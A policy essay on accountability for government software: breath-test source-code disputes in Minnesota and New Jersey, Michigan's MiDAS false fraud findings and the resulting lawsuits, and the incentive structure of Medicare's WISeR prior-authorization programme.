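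The Supreme Court ruled on these orders in *State v. Underdahl* on 30 April 2009. Although the state laboratory's toxicology supervisor had sworn in a similar case that the laboratory had never had the code (Minnesota Court of Appeals, 2009), the justices accepted that it was in the state's "possession or control" because the state's request for bids had claimed ownership of copyrighted material. A defendant still had to give some evidence that the code could help him. *Minnesota court affirms access to computer source code* (2009) reports that Underdahl had offered none and lost, while Brunner had submitted evidence that a review might reveal faults, and won.

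The clause worked because it let judges penalise the state. CMI was not a party to the drivers' cases, so a judge could not easily punish it for refusing to hand over the code, but could throw out the state's evidence. As in Houston, the agency then stood to lose from secrecy, so it had a reason to press its supplier. The state had told the courts in Underdahl's first case that suing CMI for the code would be frivolous, but it did sue in March 2008.

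### The suit against CMI

The state accused CMI of breaking the contract and infringing the state's copyright. CMI answered that it had created nothing new for Minnesota. It said the 5000EN already existed, and fitting it to the state's requirements had meant choosing among options already in the machine or nearly finished. This was a strong argument under the clause's wording, since code that CMI wrote before 1997 could hardly arise out of a contract signed that year. The state itself claimed to own only the small pieces customised for Minnesota.

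CMI also warned that someone could use passwords in the code to recalibrate or disable the machines. This is a good reason not to publish the code, but a weaker reason to withhold it from an expert bound by a protective order. CMI had been offering such access since September 2007. The state accepted CMI's terms in three cases and then rejected them as too strict.

The two sides soon agreed on a settlement, but on 9 February 2009 Judge Donovan Frank of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused to approve it. The settlement would have kept the code at CMI's headquarters in Owensboro, Kentucky. Frank thought state judges would copy its terms, and he would not make drivers who qualified for a public defender travel to Kentucky. He also doubted that a bound paper copy and a redacted electronic version were enough for a proper analysis. By then he had let four drivers join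 the suit because the state, which was prosecuting them and had opposed disclosure in their cases, could not adequately represent their interests.

A second settlement followed in June. Under its terms:

- drivers could read a bound paper copy of the code in Minnesota;
- they could examine an electronic copy only in Owensboro, between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., and only in its current version;
- the state would own the pieces written for Minnesota;
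- CMI would pay the state $50,000 for experts to analyse and defend the code in the drivers' cases.

In *Plaintiffs-Intervenors' Objection and Memorandum in Opposition to Proposed Consent Judgment*, the drivers' lawyers, Ramsay, Koewler and Gores (2009), compared providing the code on paper to handing a photograph of a gun to someone who needs to test the gun. They wrote that the Minnesota pieces of the code would not run on their own and that some automated checks take longer than an eight-hour day. They also asked how an ordinary driver could afford to find a fault if the state needed $50,000 merely to rebut one. CMI's payment came to less than $190 for each machine it had sold in the state.

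Frank approved this settlement on 16 July 2009 (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Judgment in a Civil Case*, 2009), although the electronic copy was still in Kentucky. The state described the pressure the case had put on the courts as a near-crisis, and prosecutors told the Star Tribune that they feared for thousands of cases. The drivers' lawyers called this exaggerated, since the state could use blood or urine tests instead, and at least two counties had stopped using the Intoxilyzer and were still prosecuting drunk drivers.

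Arguments over access continued after the settlement. Justia's docket for *Minnesota, State of v. CMI of Kentucky, Inc* lists a motion from early 2010 in which defence lawyers were still asking for the materials they needed for a meaningful review.

The contract helped little in these disputes because it neither required CMI to deliver a copy of the code nor specified where and in what form an expert could inspect it. Ownership did little to make up for the lack of a right of access, because the state owned at most a fraction of the program and needed all of it.

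### What the review found

In January 2010 the Minnesota Supreme Court assigned the challenges to a single judge, Jerome Abrams, who held a hearing that December. The drivers had hired Computer Forensic Services, which went through the code line by line and concluded that the machines gave valid measurements and worked as designed. Abrams wrote that this report cast "a large shadow over the hearing".

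The drivers continued with other experts. One spent six and a half hours examining the code in Kentucky, then tested the machine with home-made equipment. He said that the program checked too little of the machine's hardware and could not detect interference from mobile phones. Abrams found his experiments badly documented. The state's expert answered that the police officer running the test would notice most faults and could keep phones away.

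The state had asked in its contract for a machine whose systematic error was no more than 3%, or 0.003 if that was larger. Another of the drivers' experts, who had worked on the line-by-line review, put the real margin at about 10% for a reading of 0.08, the legal limit, so that such a reading could mean anything from 0.072 to 0.088. Abrams replied that the comparison was misplaced, because people's breath varies more than the standard solutions used to test the machines in laboratories. Hart and colleagues thought contracts work well when a buyer can set a performance test, and Minnesota had set one. But a machine can pass that test on laboratory solutions and still give less certain readings of drivers' breath. Abrams considered it a policy question whether the machine should print its margin of error.

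The review did confirm one fault. The machine normally needed at least 1.1 litres of breath to accept a sample. Version 240 of the software raised the minimum to about 1.8 litres if the driver blew very hard, and rejected anything less as a "deficient sample". State law treated a failure to give two adequate samples as a refusal, which police could charge, so a driver who had blown too hard could appear to be refusing the test. As with STRmix, people who worked with the product had noticed something odd without needing the source code: the state's breath-testing staff had been emailing CMI since 2006 about whether it had changed the rules for accepting samples. Their tests convinced them that the problem arose only when someone blew "exorbitantly hard".

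Abrams ruled that the numerical readings were reliable and that drivers could not use the code to challenge them at their own trials. A "deficient sample" result from version 240 was inadmissible unless other evidence, such as an officer's account of how the driver had blown, showed that the software had not caused the result. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld these rulings on 27 June 2012 in *In re Source Code Evidentiary Hearings in Implied Consent Matters*. The decision sent more than 4,000 cases back to the district courts, according to MPR News' *Minn. court says Intoxilyzer is reliable* (2012).

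Justice Page dissented, joined by two colleagues. He objected that an officer could testify that the software had not caused a deficient sample, while the driver could not use the code to show that it had. His objection seems right, because the majority accepted that the fault was real. On the numerical readings, the drivers' own review had left them little to argue. That answer came six years after Underdahl's request.

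### New Jersey orders one review for everyone

New Jersey got its machine's code examined sooner, without relying on a contract. Its police had adopted the Alcotest 7110, made by Draeger Safety Diagnostics, and twenty drivers in Middlesex County challenged it. The state's Supreme Court asked a retired judge, Michael Patrick King, to examine the machine. Draeger refused to show its code, so King relied on tests with samples of known alcohol content, and in February 2007 he found the machine reliable if the state made certain changes. Draeger then asked to join the case, and the justices sent it back to King so that experts could examine the code.

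In *State v. Chun*, the court ordered the defendants to propose an independent software company, and limited the review to whether two versions of the program reliably analysed, recorded and reported breath tests. Two outside testing firms did the review in their own laboratories, as the Minnesota drivers' lawyers later pointed out. King reported again in November 2007, and the court ruled on 17 March 2008, less than eleven months after it had ordered the review.

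*State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (Hoens, 2008) describes one error that could make a reading too high. The Alcotest measures each breath twice, with infrared light and with a fuel cell, which produces an electric current from the alcohol. Two breaths give four readings, and the machine reports the lowest after dropping the third decimal place. If the two breaths differ too much, the machine requires a third, for a total of six readings. But the programmer had reserved space for only four in one step of the calculation, and the overflow corrupted the second fuel-cell reading.

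Suppose a driver gives these three samples (the figures are invented):

| Breath | Infrared | Fuel cell |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.105 | 0.104 |
| Second | 0.082 | 0.079 |
| Third | 0.081 | 0.080 |

The second and third breaths agree, so the machine should take the lowest of their readings, 0.079, and report 0.07. Because of the error, it misses that reading, uses 0.080 and reports 0.08, which puts the driver over the limit.

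Draeger's own expert identified the mistake, and the programmer admitted making it. Because the machine prints all six readings, the court could order the state to recalculate every past result with three breaths. The state had doubled the permitted disagreement between breaths, so fewer drivers took a third test than should have, and the error was harder to detect. The justices restored the narrower range and barred the use of results outside it to prove that a driver was over the limit.

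Both outside reviewers also missed a routine that raises the fuel-cell reading as the cell ages, by up to a quarter of the gap between the two measurements. The programmer disclosed it. Hoens wrote that the routine undercut Draeger's marketing claim that the machine used two independent measurements. She still accepted the adjustment, because old cells read too low and the machine had measured known solutions correctly. Since the reviewers had missed the routine, she was a little too confident that the review had exposed the program's errors.

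The court ordered the state to fix the overflow in Draeger's program, switch back on a feature that shuts the machine down after a serious fault, and recalibrate the machines every six months instead of once a year. The state also had to print the program's version number on every report, notify the public and the state bar of future changes, and lock the program so that only Draeger could change the source code. Draeger had to offer defence lawyers and their experts training comparable to what it gave the state. The *Pickett* court relied on this case when it ordered access to TrueAllele's code.

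New Jersey's approach was easier on the people accused, since no driver had to find an expert and win a separate order. It was also harder on the seller. In Minnesota, CMI negotiated the terms of inspection with a customer that was prosecuting the people who wanted to inspect the code, while in New Jersey, Draeger had to correct its product before the state could keep using it normally.

### When the seller keeps changing the product

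Both courts could settle many cases with one review because the machines ran the same code for long periods. A review of a system that the seller updates every few weeks would be out of date before a judge could rule on it. Versions mattered even for the breath-test machines, since Minnesota's one confirmed fault was in version 240 of the software. The drivers' lawyers had asked for every earlier version installed on a machine, which they said would reveal defects caused by improper installation.

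New Jersey's rules on version numbers and notice suit such a system well, and they cost little. A defendant needs to know which version produced his result, and the seller has to keep a working copy of that version for an expert to test. The agency can also run the same set of samples with known answers through each new version, as police already do when they calibrate a breath-test machine.

Minnesota's ownership clause would be less useful for a product that a company sells to hundreds of agencies, because almost nothing in the product arises out of its contract with any one of them. If the product uses machine learning, its behaviour also depends on numbers the seller derived from training data, so the source code alone would not show an expert how it treats a particular person. An agency would do better to secure access to the whole system, whoever owns it, as some modern model contract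 clauses do.

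## Michigan's fraud-detection system: suing the companies that built it

Minnesota's drivers gained access to CMI's code because judges could penalise the state, which then had to press the company. In March 2017, five people whom Michigan had accused of unemployment fraud sued the suppliers of its fraud-detection system directly, seeking damages rather than code. By then the agency had switched off the feature that generated the accusations, and the US Department of Labor had found it unlawful.

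Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Judge David Lawson described it as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises*, a 2020 ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. MiDAS used "logic trees", fixed rules that assigned a set finding to each answer or failure to answer.

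### From a mismatch to a fraud finding

A case usually began when a former employer objected to a claim, or when MiDAS compared someone's benefits with employer-reported wages. Employers reported wages by the quarter but the agency paid benefits by the week, so the program spread each quarter's wages evenly over its 13 weeks. A dissenting appeals judge in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (FindLaw) imagines a woman who draws benefits in January, then finds a job and earns $1,300 in March. MiDAS would treat her as having earned $100 in every week of the quarter, so her January benefits would look improper.

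The program then sent the person a questionnaire that never mentioned fraud. It asked whether she had intentionally given false information, and then why she believed she was entitled to benefits. The second question had eight possible answers. The program ignored a "no" to the first question. If she chose "I needed the money", or said someone else had filed or reported for her, the program recorded fraud. For four other answers, such as not understanding how to report earnings, it demanded repayment without finding fraud. Only "Other" took the case out of the automatic process.

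MiDAS also treated anyone who did not reply within ten days as guilty of fraud. According to the Department of Labor, most of the automatic findings were made this way. MiDAS searched six years of past claims and sent letters to whatever address or online account it had on file, so many went to people who had long since found work or moved house.

For most sums the penalty was four times the benefits, and interest ran at 1% a month. The dissenting judge calculated that if MiDAS classified $400 in benefits as fraudulent after four years, the person owed the $400, a $1,600 penalty and $1,232 in interest, or $3,232 in all. People had 30 days to appeal. After that, the system took the money from their tax refunds, and then the agency took it from their wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff, faced a penalty of $28,380 on top of $7,095 in benefits, and learned the full amount from her credit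 report while preparing for bankruptcy.

### How many findings were wrong

The state's Auditor General looked at 22,427 automatic findings and reported that 93% involved no fraud, though the dissenting judge noted that others had since questioned this figure. The agency's own review, Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), is probably a better guide. It covers all 49,910 people accused between October 2013 and August 2015. The agency reviewed 62,784 cases in which the person had not appealed. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85% of those findings. An investigator had also looked at the other 22,589, and the agency reversed 44% of those.

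The wrong findings total about 44,100, or 70% of the cases reviewed. In most of them the person had been overpaid but had not meant to deceive anyone, so the fraud finding and the penalty were wrong. Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff, admitted that she had misreported her wages by mistake.

The 44% figure is a reason for caution about human review. Staff could make fraud decisions themselves, but according to Lawson they applied the same logic trees, so a person following the rules would repeat many of the computer's errors. Records could also be misleading about who had made a decision. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings against Mendyk, but Mendyk's file showed the program's own label, "batch", beside each step, and the steps were completed seconds apart between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

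Appeals did little to expose any of this. They resolved 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. Some people never got the letters, and auditors found that the agency failed to answer more than 90% of calls to the number printed on them. Those who did appeal often arrived at the hearing without the evidence against them.

The agency also had a financial reason not to look hard for errors. In the invented example of the benefits agency, wrong results took up a little staff time, but in Michigan a false finding of fraud brought in money. The plaintiffs alleged that the fund that received the penalties grew by about $152 million between late 2012 and October 2016, though some of that money must have come from people who had committed fraud.

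### Bauserman: the state pays

The refunds came first. Under a settlement of an earlier federal suit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, the state stopped collecting on the automatic findings and reviewed them, and Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on mismatches found by a computer. By February 2019 the agency had refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). The refunds did not compensate people for bankruptcies or homes lost in the meantime.

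The agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman in December 2014. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June, before it had resolved his protest. In September 2015 it declared its own findings void and returned the money. He sued the agency for damages that year. The state is generally immune from such claims in federal court, so he sued in Michigan's Court of Claims, relying on the state constitution's guarantee of due process.

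The case reached the state's Supreme Court twice. In 2019 the justices ruled that the six-month deadline for claims ran from the day the agency first took someone's property, so Bauserman's claim was in time but that of a fellow plaintiff, Karl Williams, was not. On 26 July 2022, in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, they held by four votes to three that people can recover money from the state for violations of its constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or that branch already provides an adequate remedy. Two of the dissenters thought that only the legislature could create such a right to damages. The third would have kept the lower courts' test for when damages were available, and thought that this case did not meet it.

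Three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) records final approval on 29 January 2024, nearly nine years after the agency took Bauserman's refund. According to Bridge Michigan (2024), about 3,200 people shared the money, an average of about $6,250 each before legal fees, and their lawyer said everyone would recover more than they had lost. They made up less than a tenth of the people who got refunds, largely because of the six-month deadline.

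Hay and Spier recommend roughly this arrangement, in which the buyer pays for the harm. But the state paid after the agency had already abandoned the automatic findings and replaced the director who had defended them. Including refunds, it paid about $41 million, well below the growth in the penalty fund. The 2022 ruling matters more for the next system, because an agency can now expect to be sued for damages.

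### Cahoo: three companies and an agency

Three companies worked on Michigan's fraud detection. FAST Enterprises, a Colorado software company, adapted its commercial product into MiDAS. SAS Institute, which also made Houston's teacher ratings, supplied separate fraud-detection software. CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consulting firm, helped write the request for bids and then managed the project.

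None of the companies that built the system had a contract with Cahoo. FAST had promised Michigan that the system would comply with state and federal law, but Michigan had supplied the logic trees and was in a poor position to complain about them. An indemnity clause, in which a seller agrees to cover claims against its customer, would protect the agency. The plaintiffs tried ordinary product claims anyway, including negligence, breach of warranty and failure to warn. The 2018 ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan lists thirteen counts. By December 2020, motions and an appeal had reduced them to one, the denial of due process, and SAS was no longer a defendant.

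The surviving claim relied on the due process clause, which restrains governments and normally does not apply to companies. A federal statute, section 1983, lets people sue anyone who violates their constitutional rights "under color of" state law, and Lawson ruled that the companies had acted in that way by working alongside state officials. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the claim go ahead. It also remarked that "MiDAS did not create itself" in rejecting the argument that a computer system, not a person, had done the harm.

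FAST and CSG then argued that the plaintiffs had no standing, meaning no injury that a court could trace to them. Lawson rejected this in 2020. In a further *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises* ruling of March 2021, also from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, he considered whether a jury could find that the companies had caused the harm. The work was so divided that each of them could point to someone else:

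- The agency wrote the logic trees and had the final say on every policy.
- CSG helped draft the requirement that the system "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". It recommended spreading earnings across weeks where better figures were missing, and urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. But it also advised that an examiner should review the computer's recommendations and that the questionnaire should say it concerned fraud. The agency ignored both suggestions.
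- FAST wrote the program and agreed to produce the templates for the letters. Witnesses disagreed about whether its staff had helped with the wording.

Lawson thought that sharing responsibility did not excuse anyone, and that the question was whether the companies could have foreseen the agency's wrongful findings. He compared CSG to a probation officer whose advice a judge follows without checking. FAST had a stronger argument than CSG because it may have had very little control over the agency's policies, but its promise of legal compliance counted against it.

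FAST also pleaded good faith, saying it had followed the agency's directions and that no law at the time prohibited automatic decisions. Lawson answered that Michigan law had required the agency's representatives to examine claims and determine the facts. Companies in this position cannot use qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they break clearly established law. In June 2023, the Sixth Circuit relied on that immunity to end the case against the last two agency officials. The majority called MiDAS "difficult to defend as a matter of policy", but found that no earlier case had established that these questionnaires and notices were unconstitutional. The four remaining plaintiffs had lost no money until months or years after the notices went out, and could have appealed in the meantime. The claims against FAST and CSG were still pending.

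So the sellers could be sued, and they were protected mainly by the small number of plaintiffs. Lawson had refused to let the case proceed as a class action because each person's claim depended on facts such as whether she had received the letters. When another woman applied to join and revive the class claims, he ruled that she had waited too long, and the Sixth Circuit agreed. The program had wrongly accused tens of thousands of people using the same rules, but its makers now faced only four claims.

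*Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit* (Muyskens, 2024) reports that those four claimants settled in January 2024, and InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K* gives the sum as $180,000. Lawyers for both companies said the claimants settled because they would have lost at trial. FAST's lawyers also said the claimants had conceded that FAST was not responsible for any of the harm. The claimants' lawyers said their clients were pleased.

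The $180,000 settlement comes to about $4 for each of the 44,100 wrong findings. Michigan had paid FAST more than $51 million since 2011, according to Bridge Detroit's *He took down Michigan's unemployment system. Now, he's struggling to fix it*. If the nearly 40,000 people who got refunds had won even $1,000 each, the award would have been about four-fifths of that revenue. But the companies had to pay lawyers for nearly seven years, which probably cost them more than the settlement and may be what a future seller would fear most.

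### Who pays for the correction

Michigan set aside $78 million to replace MiDAS and gave the contract to Deloitte, the consulting and accounting firm. Deloitte also builds or runs many of the systems that decide who qualifies for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In 2024 KFF Health News counted 25 states that had such contracts with Deloitte, worth at least $6 billion.

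KFF Health News also reported that errors in these systems could take years and millions of dollars to fix. Much of the cost depends on whether an error counts as a defect. A seller's warranty normally covers a program that departs from what the agency ordered. If the agency ordered the wrong thing, or the rules have changed, it has to buy the correction through a change order, a paid addition to the contract. By that test, the logic trees in MiDAS were not a defect, because FAST had built what Michigan asked for. A seller paid by change order can earn money from a mistake it might have pointed out at the start.

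The agency has even less reason to resist paying for corrections because the federal government reimburses up to 90% of what states spend on designing and developing Medicaid eligibility systems. At the 90% rate, a state that buys a $500,000 correction spends only $50,000 of its own money.

Deloitte was the main builder of Tennessee's Medicaid eligibility system, which cost about $400 million. People who had lost their coverage sued the director of the state's Medicaid programme. Judge Waverly Crenshaw found in *A.M.C. v. Smith* in August 2024 that the state had violated federal Medicaid law, disability law and the constitution. The system had often loaded the wrong data, put people in the wrong households and wrongly decided their eligibility. Crenshaw wrote that people entitled to coverage should not need "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering" to get it. Deloitte was not a defendant,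 so the judgment bound only the state.

Deloitte has responded to criticism of these systems by saying that the states own them, direct how they operate and decide the policies they carry out. FAST said much the same about MiDAS. This is largely true, and it is also why a judgment against an agency may cost its supplier nothing.

Under a federal law of July 2025, most states must start checking by January 2027 that many adults on Medicaid work, study or volunteer for at least 80 hours a month, or qualify for an exemption. States have therefore needed to change their eligibility systems in 2025 and 2026, and the companies that already run them, including Deloitte, are the obvious ones to do the work. The new rule also makes it important to decide what a system does when someone does not answer a letter, the step that produced most of Michigan's automatic findings.

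### Treating the seller as the customer's agent

A lawsuit against Workday, which sells software for managing staff and recruitment, suggests a more direct route. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and been rejected every time. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, allowed his main discrimination claims to proceed. Federal laws against job discrimination also cover an employer's agents. Lin reasoned that Workday could be an agent if its customers had handed over the traditional work of screening and rejecting applicants. She reasoned that the seller of a spreadsheet would not be an agent, because a spreadsheet does not take part in the decision. One of Mobley's rejections had arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read the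 application.

Workday says that its customers make the hiring decisions. Lin's ruling did not settle who was right, because it only tested whether the complaint described a valid claim. In May 2025 she preliminarily allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide aged 40 and over. She found their cases similar enough to group at that stage because they shared the question of whether a common system had screened them. Lawson had refused to group Michigan's claimants because their claims depended on what each person had been told.

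Workday's customers in the case are employers rather than public agencies, and the argument depends on statutes that mention agents. Someone who loses benefits has no equivalent statute against the seller. They must show, as Cahoo did, that the seller acted under colour of state law and could have foreseen what the agency would do with its product.

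## Medicare's WISeR programme: paying sellers a share of the savings

Under WISeR, a Medicare programme that began in January 2026, the US government pays companies a share of what it saves when they turn down a request for medical treatment. A company can therefore earn money by mistakenly turning down a request, while a seller paid by change order can earn it by correcting an error.

WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) is part of Medicare, the federal health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, plans to test WISeR in six states until the end of 2031. One company covers each state: Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona.

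WISeR applies only to Original Medicare, in which the government pays doctors for each service they provide. CMS argues that this can encourage unnecessary treatment. Original Medicare has seldom made doctors ask permission before treating patients, and its regional contractors examine fewer than 1% of claims by hand.

### Who decides

In its first year the programme covers 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, knee arthroscopy for arthritis and, in some participating states, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS chose services that already had published coverage rules and that it considered prone to waste or fraud. It left out emergency care and anything that would be dangerous to delay.

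A doctor can ask the company for approval before treating the patient. The company should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. If the doctor treats the patient without asking first, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

The company may use AI to approve a request without human involvement. A clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal, according to CMS's request for applications. This is sensible, but how much it protects patients depends on how closely the clinician looks. In Michigan, investigators had reviewed thousands of fraud findings that the state later reversed. Little is publicly known about the companies' software or how it presents a case to the clinician.

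After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as he likes and can ask to discuss it with one of the company's clinicians. Medicare allows a formal appeal only after it has denied a claim, so the doctor must first warn the patient that Medicare is not expected to pay, then provide the treatment and bill for it. Someone therefore has to risk the cost of the treatment to appeal, and a patient who goes without it cannot appeal.

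### The payment formula

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out what a company earns for a refusal:

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

- The regional benchmark is the average amount Medicare paid in that state, over the previous 12 months, for a visit that included the service. It leaves out the patient's share of the bill.
- The discount is the proportion of claims for the service that Medicare's regional contractors rejected as medically unnecessary in 2025. Medicare would have saved this money without the company.
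- The quality multiplier is 100% if the company earns at least 85% of the available quality points, 95% if it earns 60% to 84%, and 90% if it earns less. The points depend on measures such as speed and the results of CMS audits.

If the doctor treated the patient first, CMS uses the amount of the rejected claim in place of the benchmark.

A company earns nothing from a refusal if the same doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and gets approval, or if an appeal overturns the refusal. If CMS has already paid the company, it takes the money back. CMS pays only once for several refusals of the same request within 120 days, and the company bears the cost of every review. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* presents these rules as reasons for a company to decide correctly the first time.

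The 120-day limit weakens them, because a later request counts as a new one. If a company refuses a treatment in January and approves it in June, it appears to keep the January payment under the guide, even though Medicare then pays for the treatment. If it instead refuses again in June, it can earn a second payment. The definition of a resubmission also covers only requests from the same doctor, so approval through another doctor does not seem to cancel the payment for the first refusal.

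Companies may also refuse requests with technical errors or missing documents. The guide does not exclude these refusals from payment, though CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes payment as a reward for refusing requests that fail the coverage criteria. If the guide is applied as written, a company can profit when a clinic makes a clerical mistake and never corrects it.

### What a wrong refusal earns

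Suppose the benchmark for a procedure is $4,000, an invented figure, and the discount is 3%, which CMS used as an illustration. A company with a good quality score would then earn $4,000 × 0.97 × 0.25 = $970 for a refusal that stands.

The company earns $970 for a correct refusal and the same for a wrong refusal that nobody contests. It earns nothing for an approval or for a wrong refusal that someone overturns in time.

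To see when wrong refusals pay, we also need the company's costs. Suppose that a clinician's review of a refusal costs $50 and that handling a challenge costs another $150 (both invented). If *q* is the share of wrong refusals that doctors or patients get overturned, the average gain from a wrong refusal, compared with an approval, is:

970 × (1 − q) − 50 − 150q = 920 − 1,120q

| Share of wrong refusals overturned | Company's average gain from each |
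|---|---|
| None | $920 |
| 10% | $808 |
| 25% | $640 |
| 50% | $360 |
| 75% | $80 |
| 90% | −$88 |

The company loses money on wrong refusals only if people overturn more than about 82% of them. If a challenge cost the company $300 instead of $150, the threshold would still be about 72%.

The quality multiplier does little to change this. Suppose the company reviews 1,000 requests in a quarter and should refuse 200. If it refuses only those and nobody contests them, it makes $184,000 after paying its clinicians. Now suppose it wrongly refuses another 100, 20 of those refusals are overturned, and CMS gives it the lowest quality score. Each refusal that stands is now worth $873, and the company makes about $226,000, so it has gained $42,000 by refusing treatment to people who were entitled to it. The multiplier cannot fall below 90%, so a company with the lowest score cannot lose any more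 through it.

CMS has stronger penalties. It can withhold payments or expel a company from the programme, which would cost this company $184,000 a quarter for the rest of its three-year agreement. This threat is serious if CMS's audits can find the 80 wrong refusals that nobody contested.

Doctors are another safeguard, one that Michigan's benefit claimants lacked. They lose income when a refusal stands, so they have their own reason to fight it. A surgeon will probably resubmit a request for an expensive implant, but a busy clinic may give up on a cheaper injection. The share of refusals overturned could therefore be high for some services and low for others.

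CMS also requires companies to exempt doctors who submit at least ten requests in an assessment period and have at least 90% of them approved. The first exemptions were due in July 2026. This should spare careful doctors most of the paperwork. However, the company's own decisions determine who reaches 90%, and the company earns nothing from exempt doctors.

### The first months

The best evidence about the launch comes from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, received and published after suing CMS in March 2026 under the Freedom of Information Act. EFF reports that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Virtix refused more requests than it approved. According to a status report, one request went unanswered for 83 days.

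CMS chose these services because it thought doctors overused them, so a high refusal rate does not prove that the refusals were wrong. But on 17 March the agency wrote to Virtix about blank or incomplete decision letters and "denial patterns that raise questions", according to Hanson's Newsweek article on the released letters, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. CMS also required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan. The released records do not include a written reply from Virtix.

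Other letters concerned delays. In February, Genzeon had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, and CMS learned that Zyter had sent no decision letters. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a rushed start and said the faults were technical and had not affected its clinical reviews.

Innovaccer had warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished. CMS kept to the January date, so the company said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Doctors in Ohio still complained of waiting weeks for answers, and one described patients calling the office "crying in pain". These failures are more likely due to CMS launching the programme six months after announcing it than to the payment formula, because a company earns nothing from a request it approves or leaves unanswered.

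In Washington State, 16 hospitals told their association in April that approval alone was now taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. The hospitals have an interest in the outcome, but their account fits the companies' own records. Tahir (2026) reported in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that doctors and patients elsewhere called the trial "horrendous". Federal officials replied that prior approval can reduce fraud and contain costs.

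The programme has significantly reduced use of the services it covers, according to research from Brown University and the University of Minnesota described in Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The researchers could not tell whether patients had needed the care they went without. Doctors may also have stopped requesting some treatments, and the companies earn nothing when no request is made.

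In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, the health policy research group KFF expected modest savings in the first year. Skin substitutes account for most of the spending on the services WISeR covers, and their cost has grown mainly because of rising prices, which reviewing requests does not directly change.

### The dispute in Congress

The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, told CMS in July 2025 that paying companies by the volume of services they deny creates a clear risk that patients will not get care they need. It also warned that biased or outdated training data could lead to wrongful refusals. CMS responds that the programme leaves Medicare's coverage rules unchanged, that clinicians make the final decision on refusals, and that companies face penalties for incorrect ones.

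The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, did not accept that unchanged coverage rules settled the matter. It found in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act*, a legal decision of 12 May 2026, that CMS had in effect transferred decisions on these claims to the companies. Medicare's regional contractors must follow the companies' decisions, and CMS pays the contractors for the cost of their reviews, not for the savings. Medicare does pay some auditors a share of what they recover, but they review only claims it has already paid, after the patient has had the treatment.

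GAO concluded that this change could affect which claims Medicare pays, so CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before starting it. The Department of Health and Human Services, CMS's parent department, had argued that the notice announcing WISeR was only guidance. GAO did not decide whether the companies were refusing too much, and said the programme's ultimate effects were unclear.

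The Senate refused in July to consider repealing WISeR, by 50 votes to 46 along party lines. In June, however, Republicans controlled the House Appropriations Committee when it backed a bill that would have barred federal spending on the programme. That bill stalled, and a temporary spending law left WISeR running.

WISeR was still operating at the start of December 2026. Its opponents could attach a ban to the next spending bill when the temporary spending law expires on 11 December, and Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January. CMS has said it may add companies, regions and services. An internal planning document from June 2025 listed cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among the possibilities. Wrong refusals and delays would do far more harm with those services than with knee arthroscopy.

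### How to tell whether the penalties work

CMS said before the launch that it would measure how often doctors resubmit refused requests, how often they treat the patient anyway and appeal, and how those cases end. In June, Democrats in Congress who were worried that WISeR was delaying care wrote to the agency to press for more data, according to *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026). EFF's account of the released records gives figures for refusals but none for appeals or reversals.

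CMS's audits will show whether the penalties work only if they include a random sample of refusals that nobody contested. A low share of overturned refusals could mean either that the refusals were right or that people gave up. In the example above, the company that wrongly refused 100 requests had 20 of its 300 refusals overturned, or under 7%, which would look like a good record. If independent clinicians reviewed the 280 uncontested refusals, they would find that 80, or 29%, were wrong.

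Two comparisons would help show whether the payment formula is causing wrong refusals. One is between doctors who usually contest refusals and those who seldom do. If a company refuses similar requests more often when they come from doctors who seldom contest refusals, it is probably responding to the money. The other is between the companies and Medicare's regional contractors, which already review requests for certain hospital procedures and earn nothing extra by refusing them.

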